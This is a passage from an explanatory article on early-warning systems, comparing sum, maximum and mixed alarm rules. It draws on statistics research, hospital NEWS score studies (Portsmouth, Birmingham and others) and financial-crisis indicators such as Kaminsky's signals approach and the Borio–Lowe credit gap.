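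The contrast grows with the number of indicators. Lin reports a comparison of the maximum and the sum of squared readings across a million indicators, again at a 5% false-alarm rate. When four indicators shifted by 5.45, the maximum detected about 94% of cases and the sum of squares about 6%. When 2,400 shifted by 1.1, the maximum detected about 6% and the sum of squares about 66%. In the second case, the highest reading probably came from an indicator that had not shifted, because the highest of nearly a million unshifted readings is usually higher than any of the 2,400 shifted ones.

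Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, worked out how few shifted indicators make a signal "sparse". Roughly, if fewer than $\sqrt{n}$ of the indicators shift, and each shift is too small to stand out from the largest ordinary readings, Fisher's method fails as $n$ grows. Using the maximum is as good as any test when fewer than about $n^{1/4}$ shift. For a million indicators, these limits are 1,000 and about 32. Between the two limits, another test does better than both. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, found the same pattern when testing whether any of many variables affects an outcome in a regression. Sums of squares were close to optimal when many variables mattered, and the maximum was close to optimal when very few did, but neither was close to optimal in between.

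For the range in between, Donoho and Jin developed an idea of the statistician John Tukey called higher criticism. Tukey told a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, until somebody pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. The method compares the number of significant results with the number expected by chance:

$$\sqrt{n}\;\frac{(\text{fraction significant at level } \alpha) - \alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

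Tukey suggested taking a value of 2 or more seriously. The psychologist's 11 results give about −0.4, and 20 would have given 2.2. Donoho and Jin calculate this value at many levels of $\alpha$ and keep the highest. In effect, they apply many $k$-of-$n$ rules at once, from "a few very high readings" to "many slightly high ones". They suggest using this, for example, to detect a biological attack early, when some of the places that report symptoms have slightly raised rates but no single rate is alarming by itself.

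All this theory describes very large numbers of indicators. Donoho and Jin note that the hardest cases can require enormous samples, and they leave open whether their examples are realistic. A dashboard of five or ten indicators is too small for the limits to mean much, so its builder should calculate detection rates directly for likely patterns of danger, as in the table above.

A compromise between the average and the maximum may be enough. *High dimensional alpha test for linear factor pricing model with $L_q$-norm* (2026) tests whether a model of asset prices leaves unexplained returns, using formulas that raise each deviation to a power before adding them up, much as the power mean does. The maximum and the sixth power detected the most when very few assets deviated, and the fourth power did consistently well when a moderate number did. This lends some support to a power mean with $p$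 around 4, although the study had far more series than most warning indices.

### When indicators move together

Many indicators share a source of error. A heatwave can disturb every sensor in a building, and one faulty population estimate can distort every rate calculated from it. If each pair of indicators has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\rho\right)$$

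With ten indicators whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the average is about 61% of a single reading's, compared with 32% if the errors are independent. Adding more indicators can't bring it below about 55%, because averaging doesn't remove error that all the indicators share.

In the comparison of detectors, correlation between the indicators makes the sum much less effective. At a correlation of 0.3, the sum's standard deviation rises from 3.16 to 6.08, so an alarm line of 5.20 would give false alarms at about 20% of quiet checks instead of 5%. Restoring the 5% rate means raising the line to about 10, which reduces the chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 in all ten indicators from 81% to 37%.

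Correlation does less harm to an any-one rule, because correlated indicators tend to give their false alarms at the same time. If ten indicators each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% when they are independent, about 25% when their correlation is 0.5, and 5% when they are perfectly correlated. The threshold of 2.57 is therefore stricter than necessary for correlated indicators, and the rule still detects at least 92% of cases in which one indicator rises by 4.

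But setting the alarm line as though the indicators were independent wastes some of that advantage. *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (2025) compares the Bonferroni correction with methods that combine all the p-values and tolerate dependence. The combined methods detected shifts more often, clearly so when every indicator had shifted and modestly so when only two had. Fisher's method needs more care because, as *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* emphasises, its usual alarm line assumes independent p-values.

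Multiplying likelihood ratios also gives the wrong answer when the signs are correlated. Five moderate signs with ratios of 3 gave a product of 243. If all five come from the same underlying report, they count as only one sign with a ratio of 3, and the chance of danger is about 3%, not 71%. This seriously weakens the argument for many weak signs, because agreement between indicators is persuasive only to the extent that they could have disagreed.

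Knowing the correlation between indicators can help the builder detect a rise in just one of them. Suppose two indicators each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The difference between them has a standard deviation of only about 0.45, so a rise of 1 in one indicator alone is 2.2 standard deviations of the difference. Averaging the two would lose that information. A lone high reading among indicators that usually move together is therefore worth checking, even though it may be a fault.

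A builder can also set the alarm lines from past data without estimating every correlation. Zhao and Feng (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions*, look for when a large set of series changes. They use a sum to detect changes in many series, a maximum to detect changes in a few, and a combination when nobody knows which to expect. Their theoretical alarm lines were noticeably inaccurate in samples of moderate size, so they shuffle the order of the observations many times, keeping all the readings from one moment together, and see how high each detector goes by chance. This preserves the correlation between indicators, but it isn't suitable if each day's readings depend on the previous day's, as house prices and hunger rates do.

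### When an alarm is worth its cost

The right false-alarm rate depends on what an alarm costs and what it can prevent. Let $C$ be the cost of responding, $L$ the loss that a response would avoid if the event is coming, and $p$ the probability of the event. Responding costs $C$ for certain. Not responding costs $pL$ on average. It is therefore worth responding when

$$pL > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

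If a response costs 1 and avoids a loss of 50, the threshold for responding is a 2% chance of that loss. At exactly 2%, 49 of every 50 alarms are false, yet the system still breaks even. A high share of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that a warning system is badly designed.

$L$ has to include only the loss that a warning avoids. If a flood would cause damage of 50 and a warning lets people prevent half of it, the threshold rises from 2% to 4%. $C$ has to include hidden costs, such as people taking the next alarm less seriously. If that adds 0.5 to the cost of each response, a threshold of 2% becomes 3%.

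The rule applies to the probability of the event, so it doesn't by itself favour averages or overrides. Dashboard A might indicate a 5% chance of danger and dashboard B 20%. With a threshold of 2%, both deserve a response. An index that ranks B above A would order them correctly, but an alarm line that only B crossed would be set too high.

The rule also determines how strong the evidence must be. A probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. Reaching those odds takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 2 if one check in a hundred is dangerous, about 20 if one in a thousand is, and about 200 if one in ten thousand is.

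An early-warning index becomes less useful when the possible loss is extreme. If the loss is a million times the cost of responding, the alarm should sound whenever the risk exceeds one in a million, and hardly any set of readings could show that the risk is lower than that. A permanent precaution is then probably more sensible, since an alarm that should always be on gives no information.

### Rare events and alarm fatigue

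As the calculation from Koponen's banking data illustrated, most alarms are false when the harmful event is rare. A stricter alarm line helps. Suppose that one check in a thousand is dangerous, and that the danger raises one of the ten indicators by 4 standard deviations. An any-one rule would give these results over 100,000 checks, of which 100 are dangerous:

| Threshold for each indicator | False alarms | Dangerous checks caught | Alarms that are correct |
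|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | about 40,100 | 99 | 1 in 404 |
| 2.57 | about 5,000 | 93 | 1 in 55 |
| 3.29 | about 500 | 76 | 1 in 8 |

The middle threshold produces about 35,000 fewer false alarms than the lowest and misses six or seven more dangerous checks. With a cost of 1 and an avoided loss of 50, even the middle threshold costs slightly more than it saves. The highest threshold saves about 3,200 on balance, although it misses nearly a quarter of the dangerous checks.

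Figures like these mainly support a stricter alarm line, although people often use them to argue for averaging. With the same 500 false alarms, the sum would catch only about 9 of the 100 dangerous checks. If the danger instead raised all ten indicators by 0.8, the sum would catch about 48 and the maximum about 6. However rare the danger is, which detector is better depends on how it shows up in the indicators.

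The calculation so far assumes that people respond to every alarm in the same way, but they may not. Drew and colleagues describe alarm fatigue, in which numerous alarms, many of them false or irrelevant, desensitise clinicians, who may then silence alarms without checking the patient or turn them off. Bedside monitors are especially likely to cause this because they apply an any-one rule to the vital signs.

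In a case reported in the American press in 2010, a patient's heart stopped after several alarms for a low heart rate, and none of the staff on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death. If an override produces many false alarms, people may miss a correct one, which is the failure the override is supposed to prevent.

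Correct alarms can also add to alarm fatigue. In intensive care units in San Francisco, Drew and colleagues found that 88.8% of the heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false. Among 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Preventing those alarms would have required a rule about how long the rhythm had to last, rather than better sensors, because the sensors had detected the rhythm correctly.

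The idea that alarm fatigue changes what people do is plausible, but the evidence for it is less solid. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, note that researchers still lack an agreed definition of the term. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, cites a finding that 93% of nurses reported silencing or ignoring alarms because of fatigue, but that figure relies on nurses' recall rather than observation.

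Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, measured how quickly staff confirmed alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. The median was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of less than one second for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds for low-severity ones. Staff can confirm an alarm without dealing with it, so they may have been more fatigued than these times suggest. But they apparently kept responding quickly to the alarms they considered most serious. That is reassuring for an override that few readings can trigger and that staff treat as urgent. It is less reassuring for an override that only asks somebody to check, since staff may treat it like a low-severity alarm.

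## What hospital early-warning scores have shown

British hospitals use a mixed rule that adds up points for a patient's vital signs and also calls for a review if any single sign is far enough from normal. Nurses record vital signs several times a day, so researchers have run very large numbers of real readings through the score, with and without the single-sign trigger, to count what the trigger adds.

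### How the National Early Warning Score works

The National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, dates from 2012, when hospitals were using many different scores and staff who changed jobs had to learn a new one. It gives each of six vital signs 0 to 3 points, depending on how far the reading is from normal. These are the bands in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), a revision of the original:

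| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation of the blood (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
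| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, responding only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points, so the highest possible total is 20. A separate oxygen scale applies to some patients with chronic lung disease, because their normal saturation is lower.

A total of 5 or 6 triggers an urgent review by a doctor or nurse trained in acute illness, and a total of 7 or more triggers a call to an emergency team with critical-care skills. A score of 3 on any one sign, shown in red on the chart, also triggers a review, whatever the total.

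NEWS is a sum, like Canada's air index, so normal signs don't dilute an abnormal one. But one sign adds at most 3 points, so it can't reach 5 by itself. A patient who breathes 26 times a minute and is otherwise normal scores 3, and resembles dashboard A. A patient who breathes 22 times a minute, with a pulse of 115 and a temperature of 38.5 °C, scores 5 without any red sign, and resembles dashboard B.

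The single-sign trigger matters only at totals of 3 and 4, because a lower total can't include a red sign and a higher one prompts a review anyway. If the first patient were also on oxygen, the total would be 5 and the trigger would be redundant.

According to the Royal College of Physicians, the group that designed the score worried that staff might ignore an extreme (red) reading when the total was low, although it expected this combination to be very unusual. The group had no data showing that one red reading was as dangerous as a total of 5. It added the single-reading trigger because its members agreed that it was sensible.

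### When one abnormal sign is enough

An older type of system, medical emergency team criteria, uses no total score. Staff call the team as soon as any one sign passes its limit.

The Royal College of Physicians objects to a rule based only on the red bands because it would not raise an alarm for some patients whose total NEWS score is well into the range that calls for an emergency team. A patient can score 12 without any sign in a red band, for example with a breathing rate of 22 a minute, a saturation of 93% on extra oxygen, a blood pressure of 95, a pulse of 120 and a temperature of 39.5 °C.

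The College also cites an analysis of almost 104,000 admissions that compared NEWS with 44 sets of emergency-team criteria. NEWS was good at separating patients who went on to deteriorate from those who didn't, while the criteria set off many alarms. The Royal College of General Practitioners takes a similar view of "red flag" systems, which also rely on single signs, in its position statement *NEWS2 score for assessing the patient at risk of deterioration* (2019). It rates them as less sensitive and less specific than combined scores in hospitals and ambulances. Because they are less sensitive, even a hospital willing to accept more false alarms to avoid missing patients would have little reason to prefer them.

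These comparisons are between a total score and a rule that uses no total. But a hospital that already uses the total needs to know how many more patients it would catch by adding the single-sign trigger, and what the drawbacks would be.

### What the trigger added in Portsmouth

Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values*, studied this question using 942,887 complete sets of vital signs from 45,678 stays at one hospital trust in Portsmouth between April 2010 and May 2011. For each set, they checked whether the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or went unexpectedly to intensive care within 24 hours.

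At the time, the hospital required staff to call for help only when the total score reached 6, not for a single red sign. This makes the data unusually suitable for testing the single-sign rule, because the rule wasn't already affecting what happened to patients.

About 15% of the sets had a total of 3 or 4, and about a quarter of those included a red sign. To stop the sickest patients from dominating the results, Jarvis and colleagues picked one random set from each stay, calculated the risks, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table gives the odds of any of the three outcomes, relative to a total of 5:

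| Reading | Relative odds | Calls for a doctor under the 2012 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Total of 4, with a red sign | 0.54 | Yes |
| Total of 4, no red sign | 0.41 | No |
| Total of 3, from one red sign | 0.25 | Yes |
| Total of 3, no red sign | 0.20 | No |

A total of 5 therefore carried about four times the risk of a total of 3 from a single red sign, although the rules treated them alike. The rules also required a doctor to be called for patients with a total of 3 from a single red sign, but not for patients with a total of 4 and no red sign. The second group appeared to be at higher risk, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

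Each extra point roughly doubled the risk. At the same total score, a red sign raised the risk by only a quarter to a third, and this difference wasn't statistically significant. A red sign was thus equivalent to perhaps a third of a point on top of the 3 points it had already contributed.

This makes sense if vital signs are mostly symptoms of a shared cause. A serious infection, for example, tends to disturb breathing, pulse, blood pressure and temperature together, so if one sign is abnormal, normal readings on the others are somewhat reassuring.

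The one clear exception was a temperature of 35 °C or less, which carried a significantly higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total of 5 did. It was rare, so a trigger based on it would add few alarms. Reduced consciousness was a much more common red sign, and Jarvis and colleagues thought it might be more useful for that reason, but they couldn't show that it carried a higher risk than a total of 5.

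They then went back to the full set of readings and counted how often each rule would have called a doctor:

| | Total of 5 or more | Total of 5 or more, or any red sign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations a day | 220 | 307 | 87 |
| Events detected a day | 2.99 | 3.08 | 0.09 |
| Share of events detected | 93.6% | 96.3% | 2.7 points |
| Escalations per event detected | 74 | 100 | about 970 |

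An escalation is a call to a doctor, and an event counts as detected if at least one escalation came in the 24 hours before it. Using the total score alone, there were about 74 escalations for each event detected. Adding the single-sign trigger led to 87 more escalations a day and detected one more event roughly every 11 days, or close to 970 extra escalations for each additional event. Because the published figures are rounded, the true number could be from about 860 to 1,100.

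The combined rule's average of 100 escalations per event looks quite reasonable, and a hospital that looked only at this figure would probably keep the trigger. It would see the trigger's drawback only by counting the trigger's alarms separately.

Supporters of the trigger can point out from the same table that the total missed about 6% of events, and that the red signs caught around two fifths of those. Few additions to a score that already detects 94% of events could find many more, because so few are left. Whether the extra detections are worth 970 calls depends on how much of a burden each call is and how much harm an earlier review would prevent, as with any alarm.

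The count also doesn't reflect how early the trigger fires. An event counts as detected whether the first escalation came 23 hours or one hour beforehand. If a red sign often appears before the total reaches 5, the trigger could help patients whom the total would also have caught later, but the study didn't measure this.

The trigger's poor yield comes partly from counting repeated readings. When Jarvis and colleagues used one random set of readings per stay, adding the trigger raised the share of sets that led to an escalation from 7.5% to 11.3%, and the share of outcomes detected from 70.5% to 75.2%. Each additional escalation was about an eighth as likely to precede an event as an escalation based on the total score, compared with about a thirteenth when they counted all readings. This is probably because many patients with a red sign who get worse reach a total of 5 at a later check,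 so they count as detected by the total score when all readings are included.

### How far the Portsmouth result goes

The data come from a single trust. Four of the researchers had helped to develop the score on which NEWS is based, and they designed that score so that its total would predict death within 24 hours. Their involvement is a reason to want figures from other hospitals, though one of the four had also served on the group that introduced the single-sign trigger.

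A more serious problem is that staff could intervene. The hospital encouraged them to call for help whenever they were worried, and one very abnormal (red) sign may worry people more than several slightly abnormal ones. It may also be easier to treat, because an obvious problem usually has an obvious remedy. If staff rescued more of the patients with red signs, those signs would look safer in the records than they were. Jarvis and colleagues couldn't estimate the size of this effect.

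They accepted that an extreme reading can mean that a patient is about to die, and that it would be wrong not to act on it. But they argued that NEWS starts giving 3 points at readings that are not extreme enough. They suggested setting a more extreme limit for each sign, perhaps where its risk matches that of a total score of 5, and calling experienced staff whenever a reading passes that limit. They also suggested checking patients with a red sign more often without calling a doctor for that reason alone.

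The Portsmouth figures are therefore good evidence against an override at these levels. They don't show how an override at more extreme levels would perform, but the low-temperature result suggests it could do better for at least some signs.

### The Royal College's reply

The 2017 revision has a short section on single extreme values, which cites the Portsmouth finding of 40% more work for 3% more detected events. In response, the Royal College of Physicians kept the single-sign trigger but stopped treating it as equal to a total of 5. The scale of risk now has four levels:

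| Score | Level of risk | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 0–4 | Low | Ward staff |
| 3 on any one sign | Low–medium | Urgent review on the ward |
| Total of 5–6 | Medium | Urgent review, the main threshold |
| Total of 7 or more | High | Urgent or emergency team |

It kept the trigger for the original reason, that nobody could ignore a pulse of 40 or less, 8 breaths a minute or fewer, or a temperature of 35 °C or less. These examples are persuasive, but all three are unusually low readings. The trigger also applies to a breathing rate of 25 breaths a minute and an oxygen saturation of 91%.

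The change is smaller in practice than it looks in the table. For a red sign, the nurse tells the patient's own medical team, who review the patient and decide whether to escalate. For a total of 5, the nurse tells the team immediately and also requests an urgent assessment by someone skilled in acute illness. Both require a nurse to check the patient at least hourly, and usually a doctor to come. Lowering the level may therefore save less work than it appears to, unless hospitals treat a red sign as distinctly less urgent than a total of 5.

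The Royal College of Physicians also describes a single red score as very unusual. In Portsmouth, about one set of readings in 26 had a red score but a total of only 3 or 4. Hospitals take so many readings that this small share produced the 87 extra calls a day.

The revision also made red signs more common by giving a score of 3 to new confusion, which had not counted in the original score. If staff can't tell whether confusion is new, they have to assume that it is. There is a good medical case for this, because sudden confusion can signal serious infection or lack of oxygen. But the College widened the trigger at the same time as it moved it to a lower level.

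### Later studies

A larger test of the revised score came from Birmingham. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) used the first score from each patient's day in hospital, a total of 258,678 scores. It counted 580 events, defined as a death or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours of the score. The hospital was still using another score to raise alarms, so these patients' care, too, didn't depend on the rule under test.

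| Rule | Alerts | Events caught | Extra alerts per further event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 13,793 | 268 | |
| Total of 5 or more, or any red sign | 21,833 | 288 | about 400 |
| Total of 4 or more | 26,484 | 318 | about 250 |

The total alone produced about 51 alerts per event, so the trigger's alerts were again far less productive, this time by a factor of eight. To catch more patients, the hospital could have lowered the total score's threshold to 4, which the last row shows would have required fewer extra alerts per additional patient than adding the single-sign trigger.

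The trigger added 8,040 alerts and caught 20 more events. Sending staff to 8,040 patients chosen at random from the 12,691 who scored exactly 4 would have been expected to catch about 32. Chance could explain some of the gap because the numbers are so small, but a trigger that does no better than randomly selecting patients with slightly raised totals adds little.

The total score identified only 46% of events in Birmingham, compared with 94% in Portsmouth. One reason is that in Birmingham, Pankhurst and colleagues used only one score a day, whereas in Portsmouth any reading in the last 24 hours could trigger an alert. Pankhurst and colleagues also excluded patients with a decision against resuscitation, who accounted for most deaths outside intensive care.

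When every score was counted instead of one a day, the trigger raised alerts from 37.6 to 52.9 per 100 patients a day, an increase of 41%, almost the same as in Portsmouth. If each response takes an hour, the hospital would need 11 full-time clinicians per 100 patients instead of about 8. On the same assumption, the 970 escalations per further event in Portsmouth would take one clinician more than half a working year. The one-hour estimate comes from a study of a specialist team, so a ward doctor checking one abnormal sign may well need less time.

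Frail older patients are a harder test for early-warning scores because their normal readings differ from those of younger adults. In *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025) followed 511 patients with a median age of 85 in three Belgian hospitals. Of the 348 events they counted within 12 hours of a reading, 91% were urgent treatments, such as antibiotics, fluids or oxygen. Only 31 were unexpected deaths, transfers to intensive care or similar units, or sudden moves to palliative care.

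With NEWS, alerting at a total score of 5 produced 523 alerts, and adding the single-sign trigger raised the number to 879. About one in 2.7 of the original alerts was correct, compared with only about one in ten of the added alerts. This roughly fourfold difference was smaller than in the British studies.

The study's definition of events probably made the single-sign trigger look more accurate. If a patient's oxygen saturation fell into the red band and the doctor gave oxygen, that treatment could itself count as the event. Some of the single-sign alerts that look correct may therefore show only that doctors respond to abnormal signs.

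Baeyens and colleagues mainly tested their own score, which uses different bands from NEWS. An oxygen saturation of 91% gets 3 points on NEWS but none on their score, where the top band starts below 86%. Their score is stricter than NEWS on low blood pressure, giving 3 points for anything under 100. Even with these adjusted bands, adding a single-sign trigger produced about 14 more alarms for each additional event detected, 13 of them false.

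They therefore recommended calling the doctor when the total score reaches 5, but not for a single 3. A single 3 should instead lead a nurse to recheck all the vital signs at once, to see whether the abnormality is real or has passed. Rechecking takes little effort, and the first reading may be wrong. Readings on these wards were often unreliable because staff tended to estimate breathing rates without counting them.

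*Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) examined how staff at a Nottingham hospital treat red signs in practice. The study covered 765 admissions to a respiratory unit in which staff had flagged a possible deterioration at least once. It was limited to evenings, nights and weekends, when a team of senior nurses decides which alerts to pass on to a doctor. Only 6.5% of the 8,971 sets of readings with a total score of 5 or more led to a medical review.

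Staff gave much more weight to red signs than the total does:

| Total | Led to a review, no red sign | Led to a review, with a red sign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 6.8% |

Patients with a total score of 3 were about seven times as likely to be reviewed if they had a red sign. Staff called a doctor about as often for a total of 3 with one red sign as for a total of 5 with none, although in Portsmouth a total of 5 was four times as dangerous. Staff may have overrated the red signs or known things about these patients that the score doesn't include. They may also have been following the guidance, which tells nurses to report a red sign.

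These figures make the worry about the Portsmouth data more credible, since they suggest that staff intervene more readily when one sign is very abnormal. It is hard to tell how much difference those interventions made. Doctors reviewed fewer than 3% of the red signs at a total of 3, but serious events are rare, so a few well-chosen reviews could have prevented a sizeable share of them. Gonem and colleagues recorded what staff did and whether treatment changed, but not how many patients came to harm because nobody called a doctor.

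Reduced consciousness again stood out. When a doctor reviewed a patient who wasn't fully alert, treatment changed in 84% of cases, compared with 55% for alert patients. No other sign made nearly as much difference. If a hospital kept single-sign triggers for only some signs, reduced consciousness and low temperature would be strong candidates.

About 15% of the medical reviews in Nottingham, 101 of 687, took place at totals below 5. Only 23 of these involved a red sign, which would have set off the single-sign trigger. In the other 78, staff called a doctor even though neither the total nor the trigger required it, as the Royal College of Physicians tells them to do whenever a patient worries them, whatever the score.

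## What financial-crisis warning systems have shown

Economists who try to predict financial crises have at most about a hundred crises to learn from, and often far fewer, whereas hospital researchers could test the single-sign trigger on hundreds of thousands of readings. Even so, economists have compared single indicators, joint thresholds and composite indices, sometimes on the same data, and regulators have based rules on some of the results.

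### Counting signals and weighting them

The best-known method is the signals approach, which Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) proposed in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*. Each indicator has its own threshold, and a reading past it is a signal that the country's currency may collapse within 24 months. The researcher tries many thresholds for each indicator and keeps the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of quiet months with a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with one.

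Kaminsky (2000), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, applied the method to 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. The thresholds are percentiles of each country's own history, because a 30% fall in share prices may be ordinary in a small, volatile market but a sign of serious trouble in a rich country. A composite index then adds up the signals, weighting each by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. Falling output, for example, gave a signal in 12% of the months before currency crises and in 6% of quiet months:

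$$\text{ratio} = \frac{6\%}{12\%} = 0.5, \qquad \text{weight} = \frac{1}{0.5} = 2$$

The best indicator was the real exchange rate, which measures how expensive a country's goods are relative to its trading partners' goods. It gave a signal in 27% of pre-crisis months and 4% of quiet ones, so its weight is between 5 and 7, depending on rounding. Imports gave signals slightly more often in quiet months than before crises, so Kaminsky dropped them.

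Each weight is also a likelihood ratio, but Kaminsky adds the ratios instead of multiplying them. As a result, an indicator with a ratio of 1 would add a point to the total unless it was excluded, even though it is no evidence of a crisis.

Each signal is either on or off, so the real exchange rate can't add more than 5 to 7 points to the total, however extreme it becomes. When the total was 5 to 7, the chance of a currency crisis within two years was 33%, only slightly higher than the 29% for all months. The chance was 65% for totals of 9 to 12 and 96% for totals above 15.

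Kaminsky concludes that almost no crisis followed a single bad shock. This is weaker evidence against letting one indicator raise the alarm than it seems, because the thresholds were easy to cross: most of them flagged at least a tenth of all readings. In quiet times, an average of 3.3 indicators had given a signal in the current month or the eight before it, compared with 5.6 before currency crises, so a country with only one signal was calmer than usual. An override at these thresholds would have been useless, but one set at much rarer levels might have helped.

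Kaminsky tested a version that counts a signal twice if the reading is in the more extreme half of the flagged range. The table compares it with the other indices and with the real exchange rate alone. The score is twice the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a crisis, 0 for none), averaged over months, so lower is better.

| Forecast of currency crises based on | Quiet months | Months before a crisis |
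|---|---|---|
| The same 29% chance every month | 0.173 | 1.008 |
| Real exchange rate alone | 0.115 | 0.979 |
| Number of signals | 0.113 | 0.965 |
| Number of signals, extreme ones counted twice | 0.114 | 0.980 |
| Number of indicators with a signal in the last nine months | 0.121 | 0.944 |
| Signals weighted by reliability | 0.110 | 0.862 |

Weighting indicators by reliability improved the composite indices, but giving extra weight to extreme readings did not. In quiet months, the real exchange rate alone did almost as well as the four composites, and for banking crises it beat them all. When a banking crisis was near, it did worse than all four.

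These scores come from the same data that set the thresholds and weights. In 1996 and 1997, which were not part of that data, the weighted index scored 0.188 in quiet months and 0.879 before currency crises. Kaminsky considers this basically similar to the earlier performance, but the quiet-month score is clearly worse than the earlier 0.110.

Before the Asian crisis of 1997, about 70% of the indicators were signaling a crisis for Thailand and the Philippines, and the index put the chance of a currency crisis at about 100% for Thailand and 80% for the Philippines. It gave no such warning for Indonesia. Kaminsky notes that Indonesia's trouble seems to have started in its companies' finances, which none of the indicators measured. An override on any of the existing indicators would probably have missed the crisis there too.

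Edison's Federal Reserve paper *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* found that the approach anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, Edison later reported that the approach had a high rate of false alarms and could not predict when a crisis would come.

### Requiring credit and asset prices to agree

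In *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (2002), Borio and Lowe argued that the combination of warning signs matters more than any one of them. Share prices can rise because companies have become more productive, and credit can grow because a country's banks are developing. If both are far above their trends, people are more likely to be borrowing too much against inflated prices.

Borio and Lowe (2002), in *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, tested joint thresholds on 40 banking crises in a sample of 34 countries between 1960 and 1999. Their credit gap is the ratio of private credit to GDP minus its trend, in percentage points, with each year's trend calculated only from data up to that year. Their main rule raises an alarm when the credit gap is at least 4 points and share prices two years earlier were at least 40% above trend. They used the two-year lag because share prices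 usually peak well before a crisis.

The table shows how this rule and two variations performed when an alarm counted as correct if a crisis came within three years. The last column is the noise-to-signal ratio multiplied by the share of crises caught.

| Credit gap of 4 points, and | Crises caught | Noise-to-signal ratio | Quiet years with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices 40% above trend | 60% | 0.06 | about 4% |
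| Share prices 40% above trend, or exchange rate 9% above | 70% | 0.08 | about 6% |
| Share prices 40% above trend, and exchange rate 4% above | 33% | 0.03 | about 1% |

Requiring a high exchange rate as well as high share prices removed nearly three quarters of the false alarms, but also nearly half of the correct warnings. Accepting either one caught 28 crises instead of 24, but produced about one and a half times as many false alarms. Borio and Lowe attribute their low noise-to-signal ratios mainly to combining variables and measuring how far each has built up over several years.

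When setting thresholds, they gave somewhat more weight to catching crises than to avoiding false alarms, because they thought a missed crisis costs more. They didn't simply choose the thresholds with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, because in some cases they could make the ratio as low as they liked by tightening a threshold until it hardly ever raised an alarm. This is a fair criticism of the signals approach, whose best indicator gave no signal in 73% of pre-crisis months.

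With 40 crises, chance could easily move the 60% catch rate by 15 points in either direction, and Borio and Lowe chose the thresholds after seeing the results. The 2008 crisis was therefore a useful test. *Assessing the risk of banking crises – revisited* (2009), a follow-up from the BIS, added property prices and found that the indicators had been fairly successful in signalling trouble in several banking systems, including the US system. Cross-border lending complicated the assessment, since a bank can lose heavily on foreign loans while credit and prices at home are normal.

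In later BIS work, Mathias Drehmann and Mikael Juselius (2014) compared indicators one at a time and found that the credit gap was the best indicator several years before a banking crisis, while debt payments relative to income were better shortly before one. The choice between a single indicator and a composite therefore depends partly on how much notice the user needs.

### Why regulators treat the thresholds as guides

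After 2008, the credit gap became the starting point for setting the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that regulators make banks build up in good times and let them use in a downturn. Under guidance from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, the suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 points, then rises in a straight line to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10. This avoids some of the difficulty of using a single alarm threshold, because the buffer grows gradually and is half its full size at a gap of 6.

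The Committee treats the formula as a guide because the gap can mislead. If credit is 120% of GDP and the trend is 115%, the gap is 5 and the suggested buffer is about 0.9%. Suppose a recession then cuts GDP by 4% while the amount of credit and the trend stay the same. The ratio rises to 125%, the gap doubles to 10, and the suggested buffer rises to the full 2.5% when banks most need to keep lending. The gap can also stay low for years after a big boom, because the boom has pushed up the trend. In 2022 the Bank of England decided to raise its buffer to 2% although Britain's gap was well below zero.

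Critics of this discretion argue that regulators will act too late. A higher buffer has an immediate cost for banks and borrowers, while nobody can see the crisis it prevents. Banks also usually get up to a year's notice before an increase takes effect. When the pandemic began in 2020, most countries' buffers were at or near zero, but the gap was also low in many of those countries, so the low buffers don't prove that regulators had delayed. Several regulators have since decided to require some buffer even in normal times, which makes them less dependent on any warning.

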